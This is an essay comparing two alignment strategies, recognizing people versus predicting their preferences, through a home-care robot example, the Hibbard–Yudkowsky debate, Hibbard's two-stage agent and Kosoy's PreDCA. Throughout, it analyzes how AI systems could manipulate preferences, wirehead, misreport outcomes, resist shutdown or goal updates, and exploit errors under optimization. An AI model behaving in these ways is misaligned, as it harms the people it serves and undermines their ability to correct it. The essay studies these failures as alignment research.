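# Is recognizing people easier and safer than predicting what they want?

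## Two ways to tie an AI's goals to people

An AI system meant to serve people needs grounding, which is something that ties its goal to actual people in the world. How to provide it is one of the older problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem becomes more urgent as systems act for longer without anyone available to correct them.

Designers can tie an AI's goals to people in broadly two ways. Under the recognition strategy, they give the system identification criteria, which are tests for whether something is a person, a particular person or the user. Under the prediction strategy, they train the system on what people do, choose or approve of, and let it act on the resulting model.

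A home-care robot for Ms. A, a woman of eighty who lives alone and gets visits from her daughter and a nurse, could be built either way. A recognition robot has tests for identifying Ms. A and a fairly simple rule about her, such as "carry out her instructions". A prediction robot has a preference model, a learned function that estimates how much Ms. A would like a given outcome, and it picks actions whose outcomes score well. The two designs overlap, because the first robot still needs its rule and the second must identify whose choices it is learning from. But the first depends mostly on its tests and the second on its preference model, so those are the parts whose failures do the damage.

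### Recognition tasks and prediction tasks

Recognizing Ms. A involves three separate tasks. The robot has to tell whether the shape in the armchair is a person or a coat thrown over a cushion. It also has to tell whether the woman coming in from the garden in a raincoat is the one who ate breakfast in a dressing gown. Researchers call this task re-identification and have measured accuracy on it for years. Finally, the robot has to tell who its principal is, the person whose instructions or interests it should follow. That depends on facts a camera can't detect. For example, the daughter may have legal authority over her mother's medication but not over what her mother watches on television.

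Prediction also covers three tasks, because what Ms. A will do, what she will say she wants, and what she would want on reflection can all differ. Suppose she has told her doctor that she means to walk every afternoon. A model of her behavior predicts that she will stay in, while a model of her statements predicts that she will agree to a walk if the robot asks in the morning. If she fully understood her heart condition and thought it over, she might want something different from both. Anyone can check the first two predictions by waiting to see what she does and says, but no test set exists for the third because no recording shows what she would want on reflection.

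Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, gives an example of why people's statements and reactions are a poor substitute for what they want. An operator asks a machine to take the operator's friend into hiding. The machine can do this, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend what it saves on the operator and report that the friend is safe. An operator who believes the report may well prefer the second outcome, but hardly anyone who knew the facts would.

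### Compressed pointers

Neither robot comes with a full account of what Ms. A cares about, and nobody could write one. In *The Pointers Problem*, Abram Demski uses the term "compressed pointer problem" for the problem of giving a system a small amount of information that picks out human values well enough for the system to learn the rest. The system's goal can then be to cooperate with certain people, whatever their goals turn out to be, which is much shorter than a description of anyone's values. "Find Ms. A and do as she asks" and "maximize the score from a model of Ms. A's choices" are both compressed pointers.

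A short pointer leaves the system room to tamper with whatever the pointer points to. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine a drug that makes people care only about the drug. A system that correctly locates value in human preferences could score very well by handing it out. This is preference manipulation, which means changing what people want or say so that they are easier to satisfy. "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked," they write. Soares points out that forbidding the robot to influence Ms. A would not solve the problem, since every question it asks her influences her a little.

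Demski discusses a partial remedy, which is to serve only the wishes the person has at this moment. The system then gains nothing by changing her wishes later, but its goal keeps changing as she does. Designers could instead fix the goal to the wishes she had when she switched the robot on, but then the robot might work against the later Ms. A, and might even prevent her from shutting it down. Better cameras therefore can't fully settle whether someone is the same person as before, because that is partly a question about goals.

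### The pointers problem

A further difficulty is that people's values depend on their own concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth reduced this to the claim, which Demski takes up, that human values are a function of latent variables in people's own models of the world. A latent variable is something that a model infers and never observes directly. Ms. A's eyes receive only light, and her mind infers "my daughter", "home" and "lonely" to make sense of it. An AI with a different model of the world, possibly a better one, may have nothing in its model that corresponds to these concepts. The pointers problem is the problem of working out what does correspond to them, if anything.

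Demski gives the example of depression, which people talk about as a single underlying condition but many psychologists think is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI tracks all of those links but has no variable for depression itself. If people ask it to cure depression, it can't act on that directly, and an easy substitute is to convince them that the depression is gone. Similarly, a robot with detailed data on Ms. A's sleep, appetite and phone calls might get her to stop saying that she is lonely, and nothing in its model would register a failure. Demski would have the AI use models that people have reason to believe track the truth about what they care about. The AI's concept of depression doesn't have to match the patient's, because she can trust a good psychiatrist's judgment of her depression over her own.

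These problems can affect "Ms. A" as well as "what she wants", because "people" is also on Demski's list of latent variables. Soares shows how a model can lose such a concept, using the simpler example of diamond. Programmers train a system to make diamond and label their data by counting carbon atoms with the right bonds. The system then develops a better physics in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. Its test for carbon no longer finds any, so it becomes indifferent between nearly all outcomes. The part of the model that represents the operator faces the same risk. It may begin as a simple object with preferences attached and end up as a shifting region of cells, atoms and quantum fields. Whatever identifies that region as Ms. A has to keep working through every revision of the model, and it also has to determine whether her pacemaker is part of her.

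How often this goes wrong in practice is less clear. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite signs that concepts tend to converge: babies learn a word from a handful of examples, and neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people can interpret. They also prove when a translation must exist. Two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each explains the connection between those parts with latent variables of its own. One agent can be certain that its concept is a function of the other's, whatever the other's may be, exactly when the concept meets two conditions:

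- Either part of the world is enough, alone, to determine the concept's value.
- Given that value, the two parts carry no further information about each other.

The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. Any chunk of the gas is enough to determine it, and distant chunks have almost nothing else in common.

A morning recording from Ms. A's kitchen and an evening recording from her hall each show who she is, so the first condition roughly holds for her identity. The second holds less well, because her cold and her cardigan also link the two recordings. What she would want on reflection doesn't meet even the first condition. By this reasoning, her identity should carry over into an AI's concepts more easily than her considered wishes, which favors the recognition strategy. The advantage is modest because many situations contain no concept that meets the conditions, and where one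 exists, Wentworth and Lorell leave open how to find which word goes with which concept.

### Why high test accuracy does not make a model safe to maximize

Suppose the robot's makers test their recognizer and their preference model, and both do well. Three things can still undo the result.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and the conditions it is used in. Soares retells a machine-learning parable about a classifier trained to detect tanks hidden in woods, which did extremely well on photographs held back from training but poorly on new ones. The photographs with tanks came from a cloudy day and those without from a sunny day, so the classifier had learned to detect brightness. A stroke that changes Ms. A's face and habits is a distribution shift for both robots.

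Optimization pressure is how hard a system searches for whatever scores highest on a measure. A robot applies very little when it chooses between two lunches, and a great deal when it chooses a plan for months of Ms. A's life from millions of possibilities. As the pressure rises, the search finds more plans that score well because of errors in the measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model make a mistake. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda that the network no longer labels "panda" after changes too small for the human eye to see.

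A model's test accuracy is an average over inputs that resemble its training data, but a system that maximizes the model's score searches for one extreme input. Demski and Garrabrant give a bound on how much the error can grow as the system becomes more selective. If the model's average error on a pool of ordinary plans is at most *c*, a system that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *f* of the pool will overestimate its pick by at most *c*/*f* on average. With an average error of one point on a hundred-point scale, the bound is two points for the top half of the pool and a hundred points, the whole scale, for the top hundredth. The bound gives no useful guarantee for a system that always takes the single best plan from a very large pool.

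That is a worst case, but such cases provably exist. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of the proofs. One concerns a class of convex (bowl-shaped) functions with values between 0 and 1. A program can learn these functions to any desired average accuracy from a manageable number of samples, and it can find the lowest point efficiently if given the function itself. But no method can guarantee a result much closer to the minimum than half the range when working from the samples alone. The location of the minimum depends on a detail that the samples almost never reveal and that makes little difference elsewhere. Similarly, a preference model could be right about nearly every ordinary day of Ms. A's life and wrong about the arrangement it ranks first.

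Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, find that the main source of error is the mismatch between the training data and the near-best designs. When the two are far enough apart, no method that works from fixed data avoids over-optimism. However, Qian and colleagues prove that for several standard search methods, the model only needs to be accurate along the path the search takes. A robot that only chooses among routines Ms. A has already lived through stays close to such a path. It can also go back and ask her, which these methods cannot do because they work from fixed data.

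Recognizers have the same weakness. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran an evolutionary search that kept altering images to raise a classifier's score. The search produced images of static and abstract patterns that no person would recognize. The networks labeled them as digits or familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. When the researchers retrained a digit classifier to reject these images, new searches found others that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

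The problem persists more than a decade later. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined a network that labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly and 0% under attack. The images that this network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat" vary along roughly 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one class. Almost any picture is therefore close to one the network would call a cat. Even the most robust of the 18 networks they compared assigned vastly more images to a class than people would.

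These results are a bigger problem for predicting what people want than for recognizing people, because a preference model is built to be maximized. A robot normally just applies its identification criterion to whoever it meets, and only an outsider with a motive would search for inputs that fool it. I would count this as a real advantage for recognition if it lasted, but it disappears once the recognizer becomes part of the robot's goal.

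A robot built to maximize the hours its camera registers Ms. A as safe at home could do just as well with a photograph of her in front of the lens. Demski and Garrabrant warn more generally that identifying humans with merely decent object recognition can lead back to wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own measure of success.

### Who counts as a person

Nobody doubts that Ms. A is a person, but other cases are disputed. People disagree about whether an embryo is a person, and from what stage. They also disagree about some patients with severe brain injuries. A patient who is permanently unconscious but breathes unaided is legally alive in most places, while some philosophers hold that the person no longer exists. Simulated minds are disputed too. These are programs that might reproduce someone's thinking in enough detail to have experiences.

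Whoever writes an identification criterion must decide all of these cases, because the test returns an answer for every input, and leaving a case out usually means the answer is no. If the robot's test for a person requires speech or purposeful movement, Ms. A fails it on the day a stroke leaves her unresponsive, when she most needs care. A test that accepts anything with human conversation would count a chatbot that talks in her late husband's voice as a person. Designers can have the test return a probability or refer hard cases to a human. Both help, but the robot still has to do something for Ms. A while it waits.

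The prediction strategy runs into the same dispute, but less visibly. A preference model learns from people's choices, and embryos and unconscious patients make none, so the model can leave them out without anyone having decided that it should. Soares lists children, animals, future people and past people as other open cases, and doubts that a system would know which of its uncertainties matter. It might spend its first weeks asking about wind patterns and elevation, and ask whether human-shaped things need brains only after its programmers had lost interest. Soares also suggests that a system might work out what its operators would want after long thought by simulating them as they think, and that a sufficiently faithful simulation might be sentient. Predicting Ms. A's reflective wishes would then create a second mind, and someone would have to decide its status.

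### Four questions for each case

Whether recognizing people is easier and safer than predicting what they want depends on how actual designs and systems perform. One question for comparing them is what the designers had to specify, collect or prove before the AI's goals were tied to a person. For Ms. A, this could mean collecting a few dozen photographs or years of recorded choices. Another is what happens in unfamiliar conditions, such as a hospital stay or a new illness. A third is how the system responds to manipulation, and it matters who does it. A burglar might play back a recording of Ms. A's voice, a relative might coach her answers, or the robot itself might gradually change what she asks for.

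Finally, failures of recognition and prediction differ in how quickly someone notices them. If the robot gives Ms. A's pills to the nurse, the nurse will object within seconds. But if its model of what Ms. A wants has drifted toward whatever keeps her quiet, the robot will still score very well, and her daughter may take years to notice the problem.

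## Bill Hibbard's two designs for an AI that serves people

In 2001, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed basing AI systems on recognizing human happiness. In 2012 he called that idea an error and replaced it with an AI that predicts how the people on a list would rate possible futures. Between those years, he argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), who expected the first design to destroy the world if it was built.

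### Happiness as something a machine can recognize

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that laws for robots are always ambiguous and that a superintelligent machine could search them for loopholes the way a lawyer would. He proposed giving machines values instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then wire what these machines learned into more powerful machines as innate values, so that people's happiness reinforces whatever the machine has been doing and their unhappiness discourages it. The powerful machines would also learn to predict future happiness and treat those predictions as values too.

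The design therefore involves prediction, but the machine predicts the future output of its recognizer. If the recognizer misidentifies happiness, better predictions only help the machine pursue the wrong goal.

Such a system looks easy to build, since the makers of Ms. A's robot could label some hours of video as happy or unhappy and train a recognizer on them. But the recognizer might misjudge people in unfamiliar conditions. For example, a stroke that paralyzes half of Ms. A's face could make her look permanently unhappy. Hibbard saw another danger, that a machine that maximizes average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted something closer to a mother's love, which values each child and concentrates on the one who needs help, but in 2001 he had no formula for it.

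### Smiley faces and mannequins

Yudkowsky objected that a powerful machine would find easier ways to satisfy its recognizer than making people happy. His examples, in a mailing-list message that Hibbard (2003) quoted and answered, were a drug that makes people euphoric and "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with the right expressions. He expected the machine to behave well as long as it lacked the power to replace people. In a book chapter drafted in 2006, he replaced the mannequins with microscopic pictures of smiley faces, enough to tile the galaxy.

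Hibbard answered in 2003 that an intelligent machine would learn that things such as family life, shelter, freedom and friends make people happy in the long run, and that drug addiction makes them unhappy. A baby at first responds to warmth, milk and smiles, and later develops a rich set of values about its mother. Hibbard said he responds to the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurs to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

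This answer confuses learning how to reach a goal with learning which goal to have. A good model of the causes of happiness tells the machine how to produce happy faces, but it doesn't change what counts as success. If the recognizer scores mannequins as highly as people, the machine will use the same model to find that mannequins are an easier way to score well. Hibbard's example works because he cares about his wife as well as the sound of her voice. He believed that any truly intelligent AI would develop rich values from simple ones in the same way, but his only evidence was people, who are born with much more than one reward.

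Hibbard also made the stronger point that Yudkowsky's argument works against any goal defined by something a machine can detect. Goals that avoid the problem by using undefined words such as "friendly" leave a loophole for designers who want one. The argument applies equally to a preference model, which also turns what a machine detects into a score.

### Telling things apart and sorting them

By 2006 the argument had narrowed to the recognizer. Hibbard (2006) wrote in an email that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build recognition more accurate than a human's, and that tiny smiley faces would not fool it. In a public reply, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) wrote that Yudkowsky's scenario needs a machine that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't distinguish a smiley face from a human one.

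Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart doesn't settle which of them counts as a positive case. Any computer can tell that two images differ by comparing their pixels, but it needs a rule for sorting images to decide whether the second belongs with the "smiles". Yudkowsky (2006) pointed out in an email that no picture comes with a tag that gives this rule.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with a small example in *Magical Categories* (2008). Trainers give a system smiles as positive examples and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. Later the system sees new smiles and frowns, as well as galaxies, tiny factories and molecular smiley faces. One rule groups the molecular faces with the smiles and another leaves them out, yet both fit every training example. The number of candidate rules is enormous. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536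 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into two groups. The system's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others, determines which rule it learns. Extra computing power doesn't supply the right bias, and Yudkowsky argued that the network in the parable of the tanks and the cloudy days would have made the same mistake even if it had been the size of a planet.

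The rejoinder answers the charge of contradiction, because a machine can detect every difference between a face and a smiley and still count both, but it doesn't show that a real machine would choose the bad rule. That depends on how closely the inductive biases of real systems match people's, and Yudkowsky seems to have been too pessimistic about this. In the same essay he mocked the idea of producing a chess player by training a network on winning and losing games. DeepMind's AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength by training a network on the results of its own games, with the help of search.

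Yudkowsky's better argument was about timing. An early, weak machine can't make molecular smiley faces, so trainers never get the chance to mark one as wrong, as he wrote in his first email (2006). Once the machine can make them, it causes a distribution shift itself by producing smiley faces that outnumber the trainers' frowns.

The essay also gives an example about recognizing people rather than smiles. A system trained on pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece couldn't learn from them how to classify Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to withdraw her feeding tube. No ancient Greek was in her situation, so whatever considerations bear on her case had no influence on the labels. An identification criterion learned from Ms. A's healthy years has the same limitation.

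### Learning from agreement

Hibbard's second defense was to let people keep correcting the recognizer. In a 2004 paper, he had replaced the hard-wired version with two sets of learning processes. The first set learns to recognize humans and their happiness, and is reinforced by agreement from the humans it currently recognizes. The second learns how to behave, and is reinforced by happiness as the first set defines it. By June 7, 2006, Hibbard was explicitly repudiating hard-wired recognition.

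In his last email of the exchange, Hibbard (2006) argued that people depend on shared classifications all the time, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as they do if agreement with humans reinforces its classifications. He accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion that "classify in the same way humans do" described the aim better than "recognize as accurately as any human". He conceded that some cases would be ambiguous, but thought people agreed almost unanimously about what is human.

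Later progress supports Hibbard's view of what machines can learn. A current language model will readily answer that a molecule-sized smiley face is not a happy person. But the "if" in his argument is a problem, because the machine has to identify humans before it can agree with them, and it does so with the same recognizer that their agreement is supposed to correct. Yudkowsky replaced the smiley face with a molecular loudspeaker that chirps "Yes! Good job!" If the recognizer ever counts such loudspeakers as humans, their chirps will count as human approval of including them. People also don't unanimously agree on whether embryos, unresponsive patients and simulated minds count as humans, so the machine has no consensus to learn in those cases.

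### The argument from learned faces

The dispute over learned categories resumed in 2022, when neural networks could already generate convincing portraits. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile. If designers leave out a single component, such as people's dislike of boredom, the best future by the remaining values might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. Yet networks trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. A person listing human values from memory might leave out the dislike of boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose.

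Grace's evidence was a website that shows computer-generated portraits. Almost none of them had blatant errors, although she had once seen a face made of neon green goo. She thought it plausible that an AI that learned her values as well as such systems learn faces would carry them out better than she does. She set aside the possibility that a system would only pretend to share its trainers' goals.

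The portraits came from two networks, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that scores how much each one looks like a real photograph. The generator's images look human because it is trained to produce typical faces. Critics answered that searching all possible images for the one the discriminator scores highest would probably turn up something grotesque rather than a face. Grace's defenders replied that nobody has to run that search, and that even the generator's most probable face is ordinary.

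Both sides were right about the part of the system they had in mind. An AI that imitates good human behavior resembles the generator. Hibbard's 2001 machine instead picks whichever plan gets the highest predicted happiness, so it uses its model in the way the critics described.

Image generation since 2022 has strengthened Grace's side of the argument but hasn't settled it. Generators now produce faces that people often can't tell from photographs, and they handle the hands and crowds that earlier ones got wrong. They learned to do this without anyone listing the parts of a hand for them. A network can clearly learn a complicated category from examples and leave out nothing that people notice.

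But these systems succeed by producing likely images, so their success is weak evidence about what happens under heavy optimization pressure. Many have a setting that pushes each picture harder toward the user's request, and at extreme values the pictures turn garish and distorted. Searching directly for the highest-scoring image has produced worse results, such as the static that Nguyen and colleagues evolved.

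The analogy is also weak because people can judge a face instantly but can't judge a possible future that way. With faces, bad training examples are easy to throw out, and anyone can see whether the training worked. A system trained on people's judgments of possible futures will learn what looks good to them, including their mistakes. The face example is therefore better evidence of how well machines can recognize people than of how well they can learn what people want.

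### Hibbard's change of mind

Yudkowsky's last objection in *Magical Categories* applies even if the machine's recognizer matches Hibbard's concept of a smile exactly. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is strong enough, it can take a human face, wire it into a permanent smile and make copies.

Hibbard eventually came to a similar conclusion. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that the mistake was that the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited the general point to the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey. He still thought the smiley-face claim was wrong, but called it moot. In his view, then, the recognition design failed because of preference manipulation. A perfect recognizer would not have helped, because it would have correctly classified the altered people as human and happy.

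### The two-stage agent

Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* appeared the same year and won a prize from the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, for the best safety paper at its conference. Hibbard starts from the problem that an AI needs to be powerful to learn human values accurately, but a powerful AI isn't safe until it has learned them. He proposes splitting the work between two agents.

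The first agent only learns. It receives a history *h*₀, a long record of actions and observations, and looks for the program that best explains it. A program's score is the probability that it would produce the history, multiplied by a prior that favors shorter programs by falling by a factor of four with each added bit of length. Hibbard proves that the search can end. A program that stores the whole history in a table reproduces it with certainty, so any longer program must score lower and the agent can ignore it. The highest-scoring program is the model *q*₀, which includes a model of each person good enough to hold a conversation with.

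Hibbard also proves that the first agent has no reason to do anything except report its model honestly. The history is complete before the agent starts computing, so no report can change the data against which the agent scores its model. The agent also doesn't predict what people will do with the report. The proof is sound, but the design moves the risk to other AIs. The agent needs a history that contains actions to learn how people react. Since it may not act, a large number of "surrogate" AIs must act for it by talking with people. Hibbard assumes that these are safe and roughly as capable as humans. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) argues that they pose less of a threat because each one talks to a single person and none learns a model of society, but the plan still requires many safe AIs at the outset.

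The second agent acts in the world, and its grounding has two parts. The first is *D*₀, an explicit list, compiled by the designers, of the humans alive when the agent starts. This is the simplest form of the recognition strategy, because the designers can list people without a theory of what a person is. In the book's version, each entry also corresponds to one surrogate's conversation partner. The model treats whoever talked on Ms. A's channel as Ms. A, so if her daughter did much of the talking, the model attributes the daughter's opinions to her mother.

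The second part is prediction. The agent takes a possible future, shows it to the modeled people and asks each of them to rate it between 0 and 1. Three equations turn their answers into a goal. In these, *z*₀ is a possible state of the modeled world at the start, including everyone's state of mind, *z*′ is a possible future, and h_d(*z*′) is what person *d* goes through in that future. The first gives one person's rating:

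(10)  u_d(z₀)(h_d(z′)) = Σ P(z″ | z₀) · w(z″) ÷ Σ P(z″ | z₀)

The agent lets the modeled person, as she is at the start, explore an interactive visualization of the future and then asks for a rating. The model has random elements, so the interview can go in different ways. Each *z*″ is one possible interview that produces an answer in reasonable time, and *w*(*z*″) is that answer. The equation averages these answers, weighting each by the probability of its interview. Suppose the modeled Ms. A answers 0.8 in interviews with a total probability of 0.6, answers 0.5 in interviews with a total probability of 0.2, and never answers in the rest. Her rating is (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) ÷ 0.8, or 0.725.

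(11)  u_d(h₀)(h_d(z′)) = Σ P(z₀ | h₀, q₀) · u_d(z₀)(h_d(z′))

The history doesn't fully determine what state Ms. A was in at the start, so this equation averages over the possibilities. If the model gives a 70% chance to a cheerful Ms. A who rates the future 0.725 and a 30% chance to a gloomier one who rates it 0.625, the result is 0.695.

(12)  u₀(h′, z′) = Σ f(u_d(h₀)(h_d(z′))) ÷ |D₀|

The last equation applies a function *f* to each person's rating, then averages the results over everyone on the list. The function rises steeply at low ratings and more gently at high ones. The agent looks for actions that lead to futures with a high average, and gives distant consequences almost as much weight as near ones.

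Hibbard uses the function *f* in place of the mother's love from his 2001 design. The square root is a convenient example of *f*, although it is too steep at exactly 0 to meet his smoothness condition. Lifting a person from 0.25 to 0.36 raises the square root from 0.5 to 0.6. An equal lift from 0.81 to 0.92 raises it by only about 0.06, so the agent gains more by helping the person who is worse off.

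### Why the values and the list are frozen

Hibbard first considers a simpler rule in which the agent asks the modeled people of the future how they like their lives. That rule repeats the error of 2001. An agent that drugs Ms. A into contentment would get a rating of 1.0 from the drugged Ms. A. Under Equation (10), the agent instead asks Ms. A as she was at the start, and if she is appalled by what she sees, the rating is low. The agent can still change the later Ms. A, but her opinion no longer affects the score. Later designs go back further and use the judgment of a user who lived before the AI existed.

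The list of people needs the same treatment, because the agent could otherwise raise its score by creating people who are easy to please. Suppose three people rate a future at 0.25, 0.49 and 0.81. The square roots are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.70. If the agent then creates seven people designed to be delighted with everything, they all give a rating of 1.0. Counting them raises the average by 30%, to (2.1 + 7) ÷ 10 = 0.91, even though the original three are exactly as well off as before.

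With the list frozen, the seven newcomers don't enter the calculation and the score stays at 0.70. The agent might still create them if the original three wanted company, but not to improve its average. The drawback is that anyone born later matters to the agent only to the extent that people on the list care what happens to them.

Taking people off the list is just as risky as adding them. If the person at 0.25 died and the agent dropped the entry, the average for the other two would be 0.80, which is higher than 0.70. Hibbard had noticed this danger in 2001. In the 2014 book he keeps the dead on the list with a rating of 0, so the average falls to about 0.53.

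### Whether to update them

Hibbard wants the second agent to relearn its model of the world regularly, perhaps at every step. In 2012 he asked whether it should also update its list of people and their values, which otherwise go out of date as people change and children are born. One possible rule was to let the people already on the list decide by consensus who counts as human. Hibbard saw both reasons to update and risks in doing so, and he left the question open.

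Two years later, Hibbard had decided that it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to serve values that people had outgrown. He asked whether anyone would want today's world run on the prejudices of past centuries. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) looked back on the design and described periodic relearning as part of it.

Relearning brings back some of the danger that freezing removed, in a different form. As with Demski's rule of serving only current wishes, the agent gains nothing by making people easier to please, but it does gain from keeping its goal the same. Suppose Ms. A wants to stay in her own home this year but might come to prefer a place with more company. An agent that serves her current wishes does better by those wishes if its next update never happens or if she never changes her mind. Hibbard recognized that an agent might try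 to remove updates from its own definition, and to prevent this he proposed a more elaborate design in which the agent models itself. A subtler way for the agent to keep its goal the same would be to discourage Ms. A from meeting new people.

The 2014 book again offers consensus as one way to decide who is on the list, because people may one day create new kinds of beings who deserve a vote. This resembles the 2004 idea that the humans a system already recognizes teach it whom to recognize next. Unlike with a learned recognizer, everyone who starts on the list is certainly a person. But the outcome depends on what consensus means, since requiring unanimity would let one member keep a newborn off the list, while requiring only a majority would let the majority remove a minority.

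Outsiders would also have an incentive to influence the result. If the three people in the example voted to admit the seven contented newcomers, the three would have only 30% of the say over what the agent does. A company that sells digital companions could cause the same shift by persuading its customers that the companions are people.

### Weaknesses that Hibbard admits

Hibbard offers no proof that the second agent avoids all unintended behavior. He concedes that the modeled people only look at a future rather than live through it, and that human preferences aren't consistent enough to meet the mathematical conditions for a utility function. As evidence of this inconsistency, he cites an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes handed them the other photograph. Many of the men happily explained why they had preferred the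 face they hadn't chosen. Hibbard takes this as a reason not to ask people to write down their values, but it also casts doubt on the ratings that his modeled people would give.

Combining the ratings is another weak point, because there is no established way to compare one person's 0.6 with another's. Hibbard therefore limits everyone's ratings to the range from 0 to 1, which he compares to "one person, one vote". He later called the function *f* a hack, and it protects the worst-off only to a degree. If *f* is the square root, a future with nine people at 0.81 and one at 0.04 scores 0.83, while a future with all ten at 0.64 scores 0.80. Hibbard considered letting the lowest rating decide, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, but rejected this partly because a single person whom nothing can console would leave the agent no way to improve the score.

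The design also can't be built as written. Hibbard acknowledges that the universe doesn't have enough resources to compute the equations exactly, so any real version would need approximations. He also calls the arrangement intrusive and manipulative, since it requires AI systems to observe and talk with everyone on the list. It would take far more work than labeling some video of happy faces, and nearly all of that work would go into the predictions, with very little needed for the list.

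Hibbard still claims a firm guarantee that the agent will not cause human extinction as a side effect of pursuing something else. He reasons that every sane person rates extinction close to the minimum, so the agent's goal does too. The same reasoning covers anything else that a large majority would abhor. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent predicts outcomes and models people accurately. Accuracy on ordinary futures would not be enough, since the agent searches for the highest ratings.

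Freezing the real Ms. A's values keeps the agent from changing them, but its calculation still relies on the judgment of a modeled Ms. A. She judges each future from a tour of a short period at its end, and in the book's version the agent supplies the software that runs the tour. A future can therefore score well because the tour misses what is wrong with it, or because something in it happens to be extremely persuasive to the modeled Ms. A, and the agent's search will tend to find such futures. The real Ms. A never sees the tour or the rating, so she would learn of the mistake only from what the agent does next.

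## Defining the user mathematically

Hibbard's second agent starts from a list of people that its designers compile. To avoid needing such a list, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy proposed PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) in 2022, which defines the user in terms of programs and of cause and effect. The AI finds the agents that could have prevented it from existing, works out which of them are human, infers what they want and helps them get it.

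Kosoy (2023) revised the proposal in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, calling it physicalist superimitation, and has since renamed it computational superimitation. It specifies what an AI should aim at but not the algorithm for pursuing that aim. Nobody has built a version. The proposal expresses much of the recognition problem mathematically, but the AI still has to infer what the person it recognizes wants.

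### Finding the programs that a world runs

An AI that describes the world through its own sensors can end up with absurd beliefs. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan, Kosoy gives the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera, which turns every pixel black. If the AI describes the world in pixels, "physics changes whenever all the pixels are black" is barely more complicated than "physics stays the same", so an AI that favors simple hypotheses would take it seriously. The same idea becomes a very complicated exception when the world is described in particles. Kosoy's framework, infra-Bayesian physicalism, therefore has the AI describe the universe from the outside and then look for itself in the places where its own code runs.

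The same search can find people if a person is a kind of computation, as Kosoy assumes. To test whether a universe runs a given program, the AI checks whether anything in the universe would be different if the program had a different output.

Ogren (2025) explains the test in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* with the calculation 7 × 9. The example uses a collection of answer sheets, each of which gives a result for every calculation that matters. Many of the sheets contain mistakes. For a given history of the physical world, the AI keeps only the sheets consistent with it. If someone in that history has worked out 7 × 9 on a calculator, every remaining sheet has the answer 63, and the universe has run the computation. If nothing in that history depends on the answer, sheets with 42 and 16 remain as well.

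Ms. A's response to a kitchen full of smoke works the same way. If all the remaining sheets agree on exactly how her program responds, the program has run and she has experienced the smoke. A rough prediction that she would be alarmed doesn't count as running it. An AI that cares which programs run therefore has a reason to stick to rough predictions when it considers what might hurt her. This partly answers Soares's worry that an AI could create a second mind by simulating a person too faithfully.

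This test doesn't work with ordinary probabilities. An AI that is certain that 7 × 9 is 63 can't work out what would follow if it weren't, so every program would count as running. Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, the AI uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and judges each plan by its worst expected result across the set. It can then leave a program's output completely open, without assigning odds to the possible outputs.

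This approach also bears on where a person begins and ends. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks whether a human's outputs are muscle movements or the signals of neurons, and whether inner speech counts as an output at all. If engineers attach sensors to Ms. A's muscles, an AI might learn to serve the sensors instead of her. Kosoy told Will Petillo in a 2023 interview that her AI would treat the person as the computation, so it would consider the person's private reasoning as well as their behavior. She doesn't know how this would work for real brains.

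### Measuring agency

A universe runs an enormous number of programs, and only some of them pursue goals. PreDCA needs a way to detect those, and it uses a measure of how well a program serves a candidate goal:

g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)]

*G* is the program, and *G** is its policy, which specifies how it would respond to anything it might observe. *U* is the candidate goal, which gives every policy a score, and π is a policy drawn at random. The formula takes the probability that π scores at least as high as *G** and converts it into bits. If that probability is 1 in 1,024, *g* is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The lower the probability, the higher *g* is.

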